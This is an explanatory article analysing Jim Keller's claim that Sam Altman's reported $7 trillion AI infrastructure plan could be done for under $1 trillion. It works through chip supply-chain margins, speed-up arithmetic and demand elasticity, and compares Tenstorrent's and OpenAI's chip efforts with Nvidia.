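# Jim Keller's reply to Sam Altman's reported $7 trillion AI chip plan

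## What was reported about Altman's plan, and what Keller replied

On 8 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was seeking money for a worldwide expansion of AI chip production that might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Nine days later Jim Keller, a chip designer, wrote on the social network X that he could do it for less than $1 trillion. In follow-up posts Keller proposed saving money by removing layers of profit between the companies that produce AI hardware and by making the chips much faster. Both men were discussing how to get enough compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, at an affordable price.

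Altman runs OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its board removed him in November 2023, and he returned within days. He had begun pitching the chip project to governments before his removal, according to Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024). The Decoder's *The trillion-dollar question* recounts that Keller has worked on chip designs and strategy for AMD, Apple, Tesla, Broadcom and Intel. He now heads Tenstorrent, which develops its own AI processors, and in 2026 he confirmed that it was aiming to go public. Both men had a business interest in chips, since OpenAI needs enormous numbers of them and Keller sells an alternative to the ones it mostly uses.

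### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

Nvidia and AMD, the leading designers of AI chips, own no factories. Their main product is the accelerator, a chip built for the calculations AI models need. In *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star*, Nover counted only AMD, Intel and Nvidia as designers of generative AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design accelerators for their own data centres.

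The designer sends its plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. GZERO Media named Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the two biggest. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in a fab, or chip factory. Most leading accelerators then get high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Only a few specialist companies make it. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro mounts several accelerators in a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. A data centre operator such as Microsoft buys the machines, houses and powers them, and rents their computing power to an AI developer such as OpenAI.

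OpenAI was therefore at the end of a long supply chain when Altman began his campaign. Each seller in the chain charges more than it paid the previous one, and Keller calls the resulting build-up in price margin stacking. The chain is also slow to expand, because a fab takes years to build and a shortage at one step delays every later step.

### The Wall Street Journal report

Parts of the plan were already public. Fortune (2024) carried a report in January that Altman was raising billions of dollars for a network of fabs. GZERO Media gave the venture's code name, Tigris, and listed the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati firm G42 among those in talks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* reproduced Altman's 7 February post on X, in which he wrote that "the world needs more ai infrastructure" than people were planning to build. He listed fab capacity,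 energy and data centres, and promised that OpenAI would try to help, but gave no sum.

The Journal supplied a figure the next day. A single unnamed person told the paper that the full project could need as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to a New York Post account preserved at gamestartup.netlify.app as *OpenAI boss Sam Altman seeks staggering $5 to $7 trillion* (2024). This was an estimate of what the whole project might cost, but most coverage, including that account's headline, presented it as a sum Altman was asking for. By 12 February, Daniel (2024) was reporting in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that Altman wanted "to raise up to $7 trillion" and that talks were under way with the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other investors.

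According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI would form a partnership with investors, chipmakers and power companies. Existing chipmakers would operate the new fabs, and OpenAI would be a key customer. Altman preferred to have TSMC build and run the fabs with money from the Middle East.

The figure was usually compared with the size of the chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *Legendary chip architect Jim Keller responds to Sam Altman's plan* put worldwide chip sales at $527 billion in 2023, so the reported range was between nine and thirteen times a year's sales. The same article put chipmakers' expected spending on fab equipment for 2024 at $97 billion, and at that rate $7 trillion would last 72 years. Both comparisons set a total against a single year's amount, and The Decoder pointed out that the Journal gave no time period for its figure. Spread over ten years, $7 trillion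 would be $700 billion a year, or about 1.3 times chip sales in 2023.

Axios called such numbers "preposterous". The investor Sam Lessin saw the plan as showmanship, and Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, warned about the water and minerals that such a large project would consume. Altman answered on 11 February that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts predicting failure. At a summit in the UAE that week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected that forecasts of demand must assume that computers will get faster, so fewer of them will be needed. Keller soon made a similar point.

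### The exchange on X

Altman joked "fk it why not 8", meaning $8 trillion. If btarunr's *Jim Keller Offers to Design AI Chips for Sam Altman* has the order of events right, the joke came amid the excitement over Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled on 15 February.

Keller quoted the joke and replied on 17 February. A copy of the post embedded in Progressive Robot's article *Legendary Chip Designer, Jim Keller, Believes Sam Altman's AI Semiconductor Ambitions Are Costly* reads "I can do it for less than $1T". Tom's Hardware quoted the sum as "$1 trillion" and The Decoder quoted "less than a trillion", but the meaning is the same in all three.

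Tom's Hardware quotes Keller's explanation: "Start by eliminating the margin stacking." He said there were "two–three layers" of it. The next step was to "make chips way faster so the hardware matches the software", which he called "harder but doable". He described no other steps, gave no figures for these two, and did not name the layers. The chain described above has at least four sellers (foundry, chip designer, server maker and data centre operator), or five with the memory maker, so his "two–three" could refer to several different combinations.

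The phrase about hardware matching software is equally ambiguous. The Decoder took it to mean chips adapted to what the software can do, which suggests a change of design. It could also mean that processors are too slow for the models people want to run.

The Decoder also reported that Keller did not expect the world's energy supply to grow exponentially and thought that solutions would have to fit within today's limits. The article paraphrases him, so his exact words are uncertain. His view adds a reason for the second step besides price, because if electricity is the scarce input, a chip that does more work per unit of energy is worth having even when money is plentiful. Altman agreed that advanced AI would need more energy, but looked to new sources such as nuclear fusion to provide it.

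Press accounts added a good deal to these posts. Zuhair, writing for the hardware site Wccftech, treated the joke as a real $8 trillion funding target and said Keller had offered to do "the same job" for less. Tom's Hardware reported that Keller and Huang both said processors must become more sophisticated "instead of building more chips". In the quoted posts, Keller asked for faster chips and fewer margins, but did not say how many chips the world should make.

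### What the $7 trillion covered

In the week after the Journal's report, and probably before Keller posted, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information corrected the popular version of the story, writing that Altman was not raising trillions of dollars for chips. He had privately told people that the $7 trillion was the total that all participants in such a venture would need to invest "over some period of years". It included property and power for data centres as well as chip manufacturing. Palazzolo did not find the number crazy, and cited Huang's forecast that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years.

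Altman's public denials came after Keller's reply. On 21 February, at an Intel event with Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, he denied having said that the build-out would take $7 trillion, as Fierce Sensors reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*. He said that the right number was not known and that "you can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess". In March he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Transcript for Sam Altman*, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". He explained his post about eight by saying that he makes memes "once there's misinformation out in the world".

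Altman stood by the underlying idea. He told Fridman that compute is unlike the market for phone chips, where making ten times as many would not sell ten times as many phones. He said it is more like energy, because the amount people use depends on the price. If compute is cheap, an AI system might read his email all day and also work on curing cancer; if it is expensive, perhaps only the cancer research is worth paying for. He ranked energy as the hardest constraint on supply, and also listed data centres, the supply chain and making enough chips. The link between price and demand matters for any comparison with Keller because, on Altman's account, the amount of compute people want is not fixed. It would rise if the price fell, and total spending could go up.

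The New York Times published the most detailed version of the plan on 25 September 2024. *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, by Metz and Mickle, drew on nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. Under the original plan, the UAE would pay for several fabs, at up to $43 billion each. This would lower manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC, which could then make more chips for Nvidia, and OpenAI and others would put those chips into more data centres. Two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC's headquarters said Altman told its executives it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs and additional data centres (full text reprinted in the Oman Observer, 2024). One of the two said the executives found this absurd and took to calling him a "podcasting bro". TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, had been politer in public that summer, saying Altman was "too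 aggressive for me to believe" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as 'podcasting bro'*).

An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times, "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She acknowledged that the global infrastructure for AI could cost everyone combined trillions of dollars over several decades, but put OpenAI's own plans at hundreds of billions. The nine people also put the plans at hundreds of billions, but said they had once been larger.

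These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A $7 trillion total for the whole industry over many years fits The Information's report, the Times' version of the TSMC meeting and Bourgeois's statement about everyone's spending. It also fits what Altman said to Fridman, since he could think $7 trillion was needed without trying to raise it. The denial at Intel's event is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, because two news organisations, citing private conversations, reported that Altman used the figure himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he has since said publicly, in August 2025, to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

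By the Times' figures, 36 fabs at $43 billion each, the top of the price range, would cost about $1.55 trillion, or 22% of the $7 trillion. The remaining $5.45 trillion or so would have to cover data centres, power and whatever else the plan included. An OpenAI study that Altman took to the White House in September 2024 proposed data centres costing $100 billion each, with 2 million AI chips and a demand of 5 gigawatts. The remainder would pay for about 54 of these, which would together draw some 270 gigawatts, more than half of average electricity use in the United States. That lends some support to Keller's remark about energy. OpenAI never published such a breakdown, and the two sets of figures come from different months and different plans, but the fabs would be the smaller part of the total on any similar rough division.

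### What "it" could mean

How bold Keller's "less than $1 trillion" claim is depends on what he meant by "it", which he never defined, and reporters interpreted the word differently. btarunr took it to mean designing an AI chip. That is surely too narrow, because companies such as Tesla and Google have designed their own chips for a tiny fraction of $1 trillion, which would make the claim trivial. Zuhair's phrase "same job" implies the whole project. Appuals' *Industry Icon Jim Keller Proposes a $1 Trillion Alternative* presented the post in its headline as a rival to the fab network, but its text said Keller was referring to the vision behind Altman's plan, not the plan itself.

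If Keller meant the fabs alone, he would need only a modest saving, cutting the cost from about $1.55 trillion to under $1 trillion, or from $43 billion to less than $28 billion per fab if there are still 36 of them. His two steps do not suit that target well, because faster chips reduce the number of factories needed, not the cost of building each one. If he meant the entire build-out, with the same buildings and power stations, he would have to cut the cost by a factor of five to seven, and neither chip profit margins nor chip speed has much effect on the price of land or a power plant.

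The steps fit best with a third reading, in which "it" is the amount of compute that Altman's trillions would have bought. Cheaper hardware and faster chips both lower the cost of a given amount of computing. Faster chips would also reduce the number of fabs, buildings and power stations required, as long as each chip's electricity use grew more slowly than its speed. The remark about energy also supports this reading. However, this is an inference from the follow-up posts, and Keller was answering a joke with a round number. He also cannot have been pricing the list that Altman reportedly gave TSMC, because the figure of 36 fabs became public seven months after his post.

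## Could the cost fall below $1 trillion? The arithmetic of Keller's two steps

Keller published no calculation with his posts, so outsiders can only test whether his two steps are large enough. If he meant to supply the compute that $7 trillion would have bought, he had to cut its cost to less than a seventh of that amount. On fairly generous assumptions, removing margins would cut the cost by a little under half. Chips would then have to be almost four times as fast, at the same price and power, to achieve the rest of the reduction.

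### Removing the margins

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it. A seller with a direct cost of C and a gross margin of m charges C/(1 − m). At a margin of 50% the price is twice the cost, and at 75% it is four times. When one company's price becomes the next company's cost, these multipliers compound.

Recent company results provide gross margins for the formula. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, put TSMC's at 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The server maker Supermicro had 12.7%, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its filing, *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). The table shows how $100 of TSMC's manufacturing cost grows along the supply chain, assuming that each company buys only the previous company's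 product.

| Seller | Gross margin | Direct cost | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 66.4% | $100 | $298 |
| Nvidia | 74.8% | $298 | $1,181 |
| Supermicro | 12.7% | $1,181 | $1,353 |

The last price is 13.5 times the first cost. That multiple is too high for a real server because some parts enter the chain later. Nvidia also buys HBM from memory makers, and Supermicro buys ordinary processors and cooling from other firms. The memory is a large addition. Keller told Morgan in a 2023 interview, *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines*, that the HBM in Nvidia's H100 accelerator was worth more than Nvidia's own silicon.

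Nvidia's margin is the biggest of the three. The company does not publish what each accelerator costs to make, but its gross margin was 74.8% on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so its direct costs were about $29 billion, or a quarter of revenue. At that average, an accelerator selling for $30,000 would cost Nvidia about $7,600, including the profits of TSMC and the memory makers.

Keller had complained about such margins in the 2023 interview, before he replied to Altman. He said that a company building its own product could "not pay 60 percent or 80 percent gross margin to someone else". He thought a seller with a margin much under 10% would struggle to make money, while one above 50% would invite competition. If Nvidia cut its gross margin to 50%, its prices would halve, and at 10% they would fall 3.6-fold. If TSMC and Nvidia both cut theirs to 50%, the final price in the table would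 fall about threefold.

Competition has not yet pushed either company's margin into that range. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's margin was 1.4 percentage points higher in the latest quarter than a year earlier, although the company expects 71% to 72% next quarter. Server makers have much less margin to cut. Supermicro (2026) reported a margin of 9.9% for the first three months of the year and 17.5% for the next three, so its recent figures are near the bottom of Keller's range.

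Data centre operators add another layer. Keller told Morgan that growing companies find they pay "3X or more" to run AI in the cloud compared with their own data centres, depending on what they buy and how many years they spread the cost over. He also objected to Nvidia's high-margin network switches, which Tenstorrent avoids by connecting its chips directly. Either could be one of the "two–three layers" in his post.

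But the formula C/(1 − m) describes a company's accounts, not how it sets prices. If TSMC charged Nvidia less, Nvidia could keep the difference as long as customers were competing for scarce accelerators. To eliminate a margin, a buyer has to take over that step itself or find a rival supplier that charges less.

### What the margins pay for

Nvidia's gross margin has to cover its operating expenses, which include the pay of the engineers who design its chips and software. These expenses were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter. If Nvidia had charged only enough to cover them and its direct costs, its prices would have been about a third of what they were. So a seller that still pays its engineers can offer a threefold cut at most, unless it is more efficient than Nvidia or gets its parts for less.

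TSMC needs its margin partly to build factories. A Taiwanese report, 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*, puts the company's 2026 capital spending at $60 billion to $64 billion. New technology also lowers the margin at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed a fall in the margin from the previous quarter to growing shipments of chips made with TSMC's newest process. Nvidia could lose heavily if demand collapsed, because it commits to buying supply in advance. Those commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

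Even so, both companies earn far more than they need to cover these costs. TSMC's operating profit for the third quarter was about $27 billion, while its capital spending was roughly $15 billion to $16 billion a quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in three months, three times its operating expenses. Keller was right that there is a lot of profit to remove, but someone would still have to find a way to remove it.

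A buyer who built the whole supply chain to avoid other companies' profit margins would still have to pay for capital. Axios calculated that borrowing $7 trillion would cost $280 billion a year at 4%, the US government's borrowing rate at the time. At that rate, $1 trillion would cost $40 billion a year, but private investors would want a higher return for a venture this risky.

Removing chip sellers' margins also would not make a fab cheaper to build. The owner pays construction firms and equipment makers, who would charge the same whether Nvidia's margin was 75% or zero. If TSMC gave up its profit, its chips would cost less, but it would have less money to build its next factory, which would cost as much as before.

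### Making the chips faster

Faster chips save on buildings and power plants as well as on accelerators. Suppose accelerators make up a share s of the cost of a data centre build-out. If their price falls by a factor of p and each one does k times as much work, the cost of the same computing falls to

(s/p + 1 − s) / k

of what it was. Take s as 60%, which is an assumption and not a measured share. The $100 billion data centres in OpenAI's 2024 study work out at $50,000 of total cost per chip. A 60% share would mean $30,000 for the accelerator and $20,000 for everything else.

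If Nvidia sold at direct cost, accelerator prices would fall roughly fourfold, and accelerators would shrink from 60% of the original bill to 15%. The other 40% would not change, so the total would be 55% of $7 trillion, or $3.85 trillion. Even free accelerators would leave a bill of $2.8 trillion, so Keller needs his second step. To get from $3.85 trillion to $1 trillion, each chip would have to do about 3.9 times as much work. With the lower reported figure of $5 trillion, each would have to do 2.75 times as much.

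The required speed-up depends on the share of the cost assumed to go to accelerators. Starting from $7 trillion, it is 4.9 times if that share is 40% and 2.8 times if it is 80%. If accelerator prices fall only to a third of their current level, as they would if the seller still had to cover Nvidia's operating expenses, a 60% share requires a speed-up of 4.2 times.

Electricity use matters more than any of these. The calculation assumes that the faster chip draws no more power than the old one. If it draws twice as much, and the cost of buildings and power supply also doubles, the required speed-up rises from 3.9 times to about 6.7 times. This assumption is especially important because Keller reportedly thought the world's energy supply would not grow exponentially.

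The 3.9-fold speed-up in Keller's "harder but doable" step is about as much improvement as the industry had managed in the previous six years, and it would have to come without the rise in price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI* compared the V100, an Nvidia accelerator it dated to 2018, with the H200, which was current when Keller posted. The V100 could do 125 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers and the H200 could do 1,979 trillion, a 16-fold gain. But the H200's figure includes a feature the V100 lacked, which doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros, and the H200 draws up to 700 watts against the V100's 300. After allowing for both differences, the gain per watt was about 3.4 times. Chips can gain more by using shorter, less precise numbers, but the H200 was also much more expensive than the V100.

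Keller could count ordinary progress towards that target only if the $7 trillion figure didn't already include it. If the figure was the cost of buying 2024 chips for years to come, normal improvement would provide much of the reduction he needs. If it already allowed for better chips each year, he would have to beat the trend by a factor of 3.9. None of the reports of Altman's plan makes clear which it was.

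Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, assumed that Altman's figure did not account for computers getting faster. When an interviewer at the UAE summit asked how many GPUs (Nvidia's type of accelerator) $7 trillion would buy, Huang answered, "Apparently all the GPUs," Quartz reported. He added that anyone who assumed computers would never get faster might conclude that we need "14 different planets and three different galaxies and four more suns". He claimed that Nvidia had advanced AI a million times in ten years, and he expected computers to become a million times faster in the next ten.

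A million-fold gain in a decade is about fourfold every year, enough to achieve Keller's second step in one year. The speeds of Nvidia's chips grew far more slowly, so most of a million-fold gain would have to come from better software, less precise arithmetic and linking many more chips together, and those extra chips cost money. Axios restated the claim as a million-fold fall in the cost of compute, which goes further than Huang's quoted words.

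Huang still expected spending to grow. He forecast $1 trillion in new data centres, which would double the value of those already built, according to Data Center Dynamics. That is close to Keller's figure, but Huang was predicting what customers would buy, not estimating the cost of the capacity Altman wanted. He also had a commercial interest in the argument, because Nvidia sells the faster computers that he said would make a giant build-out unnecessary, and a large increase in chip capacity could have ended the shortage that was supporting its margins. But according to a later New York Times account, Altman's fabs would have made more chips for Nvidia, so the plan might have helped the company too.

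### If Keller meant only the fabs

Keller could build 23 of Altman's reported 36 fabs for less than $1 trillion, at $43 billion each. Those 23 could replace all 36 if each silicon wafer yielded about 1.6 times as much computing power, which is a much easier target than 3.9 times. The gain has to be per wafer, because a chip that is twice as fast only because it uses twice as much silicon doesn't reduce the number of fabs needed.

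Stacy Rasgon, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated for Quartz that $7 trillion would buy more than 200 leading-edge fabs at $30 billion each. At that lower price, 36 fabs would cost $1.08 trillion, and Keller would need to save only 8% to get below $1 trillion. Rasgon simply divided $7 trillion by the price of a fab and made no assumption about how many chips the fabs would produce.

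Bernstein's 2026 estimate for Terafab, Elon Musk's project to make and package logic and memory chips under one roof, started from output instead. Musk eventually wants to produce enough chips each year to draw one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*, Bernstein's analysts divided that figure by the power draw of a rack of accelerators to get the number of racks, then worked back to chips and wafers. They estimated that the project would need about 25 million logic wafers and 16 million memory wafers a year, which would require up to 358 fabs and cost $5 trillion.

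The number of fabs does not match the cost. At $35 billion each (the article has "$35 million", evidently a misprint), 358 fabs would cost $12.5 trillion. Tom's Hardware recalculated with what it considered more realistic factory sizes and got 105 logic fabs costing $3.15 trillion, if every chip worked. Allowing for defects and adding memory and packaging plants raised the total well above $4 trillion. Bernstein's $5 trillion is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but it covers only chip production, whereas Altman's $7 trillion reportedly included data centres and power.

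The Terafab figures also allow a rough estimate of what Altman's 36 fabs could have produced. If they all made AI processors and a fifth of the chips were defective, a year's output would draw about 275 gigawatts. The rest of the $7 trillion would have bought 270 gigawatts of data centres, so the fabs could have filled them in a year, and their chips would have needed about as much new capacity every year after that. This estimate mixes 2026 chips with 2024 costs, but it suggests that cheaper fabs would do little to reduce the largest cost, the data centres.

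Supplies of materials and equipment would also limit the plan. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who used to work at IBM, told Quartz that building 100 or 200 fabs would require new steel mills and concrete plants, and that getting enough of the ultraviolet machines that print the chips could take decades. A $1 trillion programme would be easier, but it would still equal about 16 years of TSMC's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

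### Whether cheaper compute would mean less spending

The arithmetic so far is based on a fixed amount of compute, but Altman argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would use more if the price fell.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is constant, a sevenfold price cut multiplies use by 7 to the power e. Total spending is price times quantity, so the price cut lowers spending when e is below 1 and raises it when e is above 1. The table starts from spending of $7 trillion.

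| Elasticity | Compute used after a sevenfold price cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | $1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times as much | $2.6 trillion |
| 1 | 7 times as much | $7 trillion |
| 1.5 | 18.5 times as much | $18.5 trillion |

Keller's total holds only in the first row, where people buy no more compute when it becomes seven times cheaper. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, he would have to cut the price 49-fold to bring spending down to $1 trillion. Altman gave no elasticity, but his example of an AI system that would read his email all day if compute were cheap enough implies that use would grow a lot. So even if Keller is right that $1 trillion would buy what Altman wanted for $7 trillion, the world might still spend $7 trillion.

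## What chip products and AI spending since 2024 show about cost

Tenstorrent now sells servers built along the lines Keller suggested to Altman, and says they run a large AI model at about a fifth of Nvidia's cost. There is little independent evidence for that ratio, and Tenstorrent has built few of the servers. OpenAI has designed its own chip to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The industry's spending has kept rising despite both products. Four American companies alone would invest about $1.3 trillion from 2024 through 2026 under plans announced early in 2026.

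### How Tenstorrent tries to cut the cost

Tenstorrent's main product is the Galaxy Blackhole, a server with 32 Blackhole chips. Each chip uses GDDR6, the ordinary memory found in graphics cards, instead of HBM. A chipmaker using HBM has to mount it and the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Keller said at the server's launch that such a package "will never be cheap", according to Tenstorrent's *TT-Deploy*. The chip is also made on a 6-nanometre process, according to Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent’s Galaxy Blackhole*. That process is much older than those used for the newest accelerators.

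GDDR6 is much slower than HBM, and memory speed matters for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to read a large part of the model from memory for each one. Tenstorrent's *Run Anything, Fast* lists 16 terabytes a second of GDDR6 bandwidth for the whole server, which is as much as two of Nvidia's B300 accelerators have.

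Tenstorrent makes up for this by using the slow memory less. Each server has 6.2 gigabytes of SRAM, a small, fast memory on the chips with about 180 times the bandwidth of the GDDR6. The company's software works out in advance how data should move through a model, then passes results straight from one processor to the next, where a GPU would more often write them to memory and read them back. Keller told Morgan in 2023 that his chips needed "significantly less memory bandwidth" as a result.

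The method works best with many chips. Keller told Ward-Foxton (2026), in *Jim Keller*, that with enough chips a model's data fits entirely into SRAM, but with fewer the chips fetch some of it from slower memory and lose speed. Tenstorrent's main demonstration uses DeepSeek-671B, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would fill the SRAM of about 54 servers. The demonstration used 16 servers, so most of the model must have been in the slower memory, GDDR6.

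Ethernet, the standard networking technology, connects the chips. A Galaxy server has up to 56 external ports, where a GPU server might have eight by Keller's count. Operators can cable up to 36 servers (1,152 chips) together without buying a network switch, because idle servers can forward the traffic. Switches are among the high-margin products Keller had complained about.

Galaxy's price therefore doesn't include Nvidia's margin, HBM or switches. Tenstorrent still has to pay for chip manufacturing, memory and the AMD processor in each server, and it adds its own margin.

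### What the servers have achieved

In 2023 Morgan asked Keller how far Tenstorrent's chips could lower the cost of training AI models. "Our target is 5X to 10X cheaper," Keller replied, and agreed that he meant cheaper than GPU systems of similar performance. He also described start-ups that would spend $40 million on Nvidia hardware when they could get the same performance from Tenstorrent for $10 million, though with "a lot more work". This fourfold saving does not include the cost of the extra work.

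The results Tenstorrent published in 2026 are mostly about inference, so they don't test that target directly. The best known is the DeepSeek demonstration. Ward-Foxton reported that 16 Galaxy servers (512 chips in total) could run the model at up to 350 tokens per second per user with 32 simultaneous users. If all 32 got the full speed, the total would be 11,200 tokens per second, or about 22 per chip.

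These are company figures, and they changed between April and July. Tenstorrent (2026) listed "350+" tokens per second in its 28 April release. Futurum reported that the company demonstrated 308 at the launch event on 1 May, with the 350 version still to come. In July, Tenstorrent reported more than 400 on the same model.

At the launch, Tenstorrent also put its cost at $6 per million tokens and that of Nvidia's GB300 at about $30, Mujtaba reported in *Tenstorrent Vows to ‘Crush Everyone’ as Galaxy Blackhole Hits 350 Tokens/s*. A rough calculation suggests that the $6 is realistic. Sixteen servers cost $2.56 million at the current list price of $160,000 each, or $73 an hour over four years. Electricity for 160 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $16 an hour. The servers would produce about 40 million tokens an hour, so hardware and power would cost $2.20 per million tokens if the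 machines were never idle. The other $3.80 has to cover idle time, the building, staff and any profit.

However, Galaxy's list price has risen 45% since April, when it started at $110,000. If hardware were the only cost and Nvidia's prices had stayed the same, a fivefold advantage at launch would have shrunk to about 3.4-fold.

In a Business Wire release, the cloud provider Cirrascale put Galaxy at "approximately half the cost of leading GPU alternatives", a much smaller saving than fivefold. Justen Aguillon of Equinix, which rents out data centre space, said at the launch that Tenstorrent systems drew a half to a third as much power on average. Lower power draw saves energy only if the machine does as much work. Both companies offer Tenstorrent hardware to their own customers.

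Keller told Ward-Foxton that some buyers had $100 million orders with Nvidia that would not ship for a year, so they had "taken a $20 million Tenstorrent machine because it's a lot cheaper". He did not say that the two machines could do the same work, and the waiting time was part of the reason for buying. The $20 million also exceeds the price of the biggest order he described, 96 servers, which would have cost $10.6 million at the April price and $15.4 million at the current one. Networking, storage and support could account for the difference, or Keller may have been speaking imprecisely.

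### Independent tests against Nvidia

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how fast and how cheaply different chips run AI models. The hardware list in *About InferenceX* includes accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from Tenstorrent, so readers can use the benchmark to check only the Nvidia side of Tenstorrent's comparison.

Nvidia's cost depends heavily on how fast each user wants an answer. A server can work for many users at once and give each a slow stream of tokens, or serve a few of them quickly and produce far fewer tokens in total. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which covers the same 671-billion-parameter model, the cost of running it on Nvidia's GB300 system was:

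| Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 85 tokens per second | $0.06 |
| 152 tokens per second | $0.24 |
| 219 tokens per second | $2.28 |

The cost rose 37-fold while the speed rose 2.6-fold. If that trend continued to 350 tokens per second, $30 would not be surprising, but the comparison stops well short of that speed. The SemiAnalysis and Tenstorrent figures also measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted tokens in both the prompt and the answer, and it used the costs of a very large company that owns its hardware. Futurum described Tenstorrent's $6 as a price for output tokens only. Half the tokens in the SemiAnalysis test were output, so Nvidia's cost at the highest speed would be about $4.60 per million output tokens.

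Tenstorrent's claimed advantage is therefore for very fast answers, which are valuable to a programmer waiting for an AI agent to finish a long series of steps. Someone summarising a million documents overnight would choose the slow end of the table, where Nvidia's hardware costs pennies. Tenstorrent's $6 figure can't be used to estimate what Galaxy would cost at those slower speeds.

There are few independent tests of Tenstorrent's hardware. Futurum reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed it producing a five-second video in 3.5 seconds, against a previous record of 20.9 seconds. The test confirms a large gain in speed but did not measure cost. *Numerical Kernels on a Spatial Accelerator* (2026) compared one of the company's Wormhole chips with Nvidia's H100 on a method for solving large systems of equations. Wormhole took 4.3 times as long with 16-bit numbers and 8.8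 times as long with 32-bit numbers. This was scientific computing, not AI, and Wormhole is a smaller chip of an earlier generation, so the result doesn't contradict the DeepSeek figures. Tenstorrent's documentation site links to a review and summarizes it as finding that independent benchmarks "remain sparse" and that firmware changes had reduced some earlier performance claims.

### The size of Tenstorrent's business

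In June Keller said Tenstorrent was building 1,000 Galaxy servers and had sold at least half. Ten customers had them on site. The largest customer, ai&, a Japanese company run by a former Tenstorrent executive, had installed more than 120 by July.

At list prices, 1,000 servers are worth $110 million to $160 million. In its latest quarter, Nvidia took in $160 million about every three hours. The servers contain 32,000 chips in total, while a single data centre in OpenAI's 2024 proposal would have had 2 million, most likely much more powerful ones.

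Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion from investors in October at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in 2024, according to Dina (2026), in *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*. The company had discussed a sale with Intel and Qualcomm earlier in the year. Keller said it could compete on price and take orders that may be too small for bigger rivals. That is a sensible business for a firm with 1,150 employees, but to supply the whole industry, Tenstorrent would need far more manufacturing capacity and memory, and its suppliers could raise their prices as it bought more.

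The DeepSeek results are also not evidence that Keller's 2023 target is achievable for training frontier models, the most capable ones, though it might be. Tenstorrent advertises Galaxy for training as well as inference, but the DeepSeek demonstration ran a finished model on 512 small chips. Training a frontier model can require keeping tens of thousands of accelerators working in step for weeks.

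### OpenAI's attempt to avoid Nvidia's margin

OpenAI has tried a different way of removing a supplier's profit. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip designed with the American chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) said the project went from design to production in nine months, with help from its own AI models. OpenAI wants custom chips to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

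OpenAI's Jalapeño chip removes Nvidia from the supply chain but keeps most of the other suppliers. Broadcom shares the design work, and TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. All About Circuits reports that Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helps with the boards, racks and complete systems. The chip also uses HBM4, the newest generation of the memory that Keller avoids, so OpenAI still depends on the few companies that make it.

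The only published estimate of the saving comes from Broadcom, one of these suppliers. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that early samples cost roughly 50% less to use than typical AI GPUs (Quartz, 2026). HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* noted at the time that all the performance figures came from the companies themselves.

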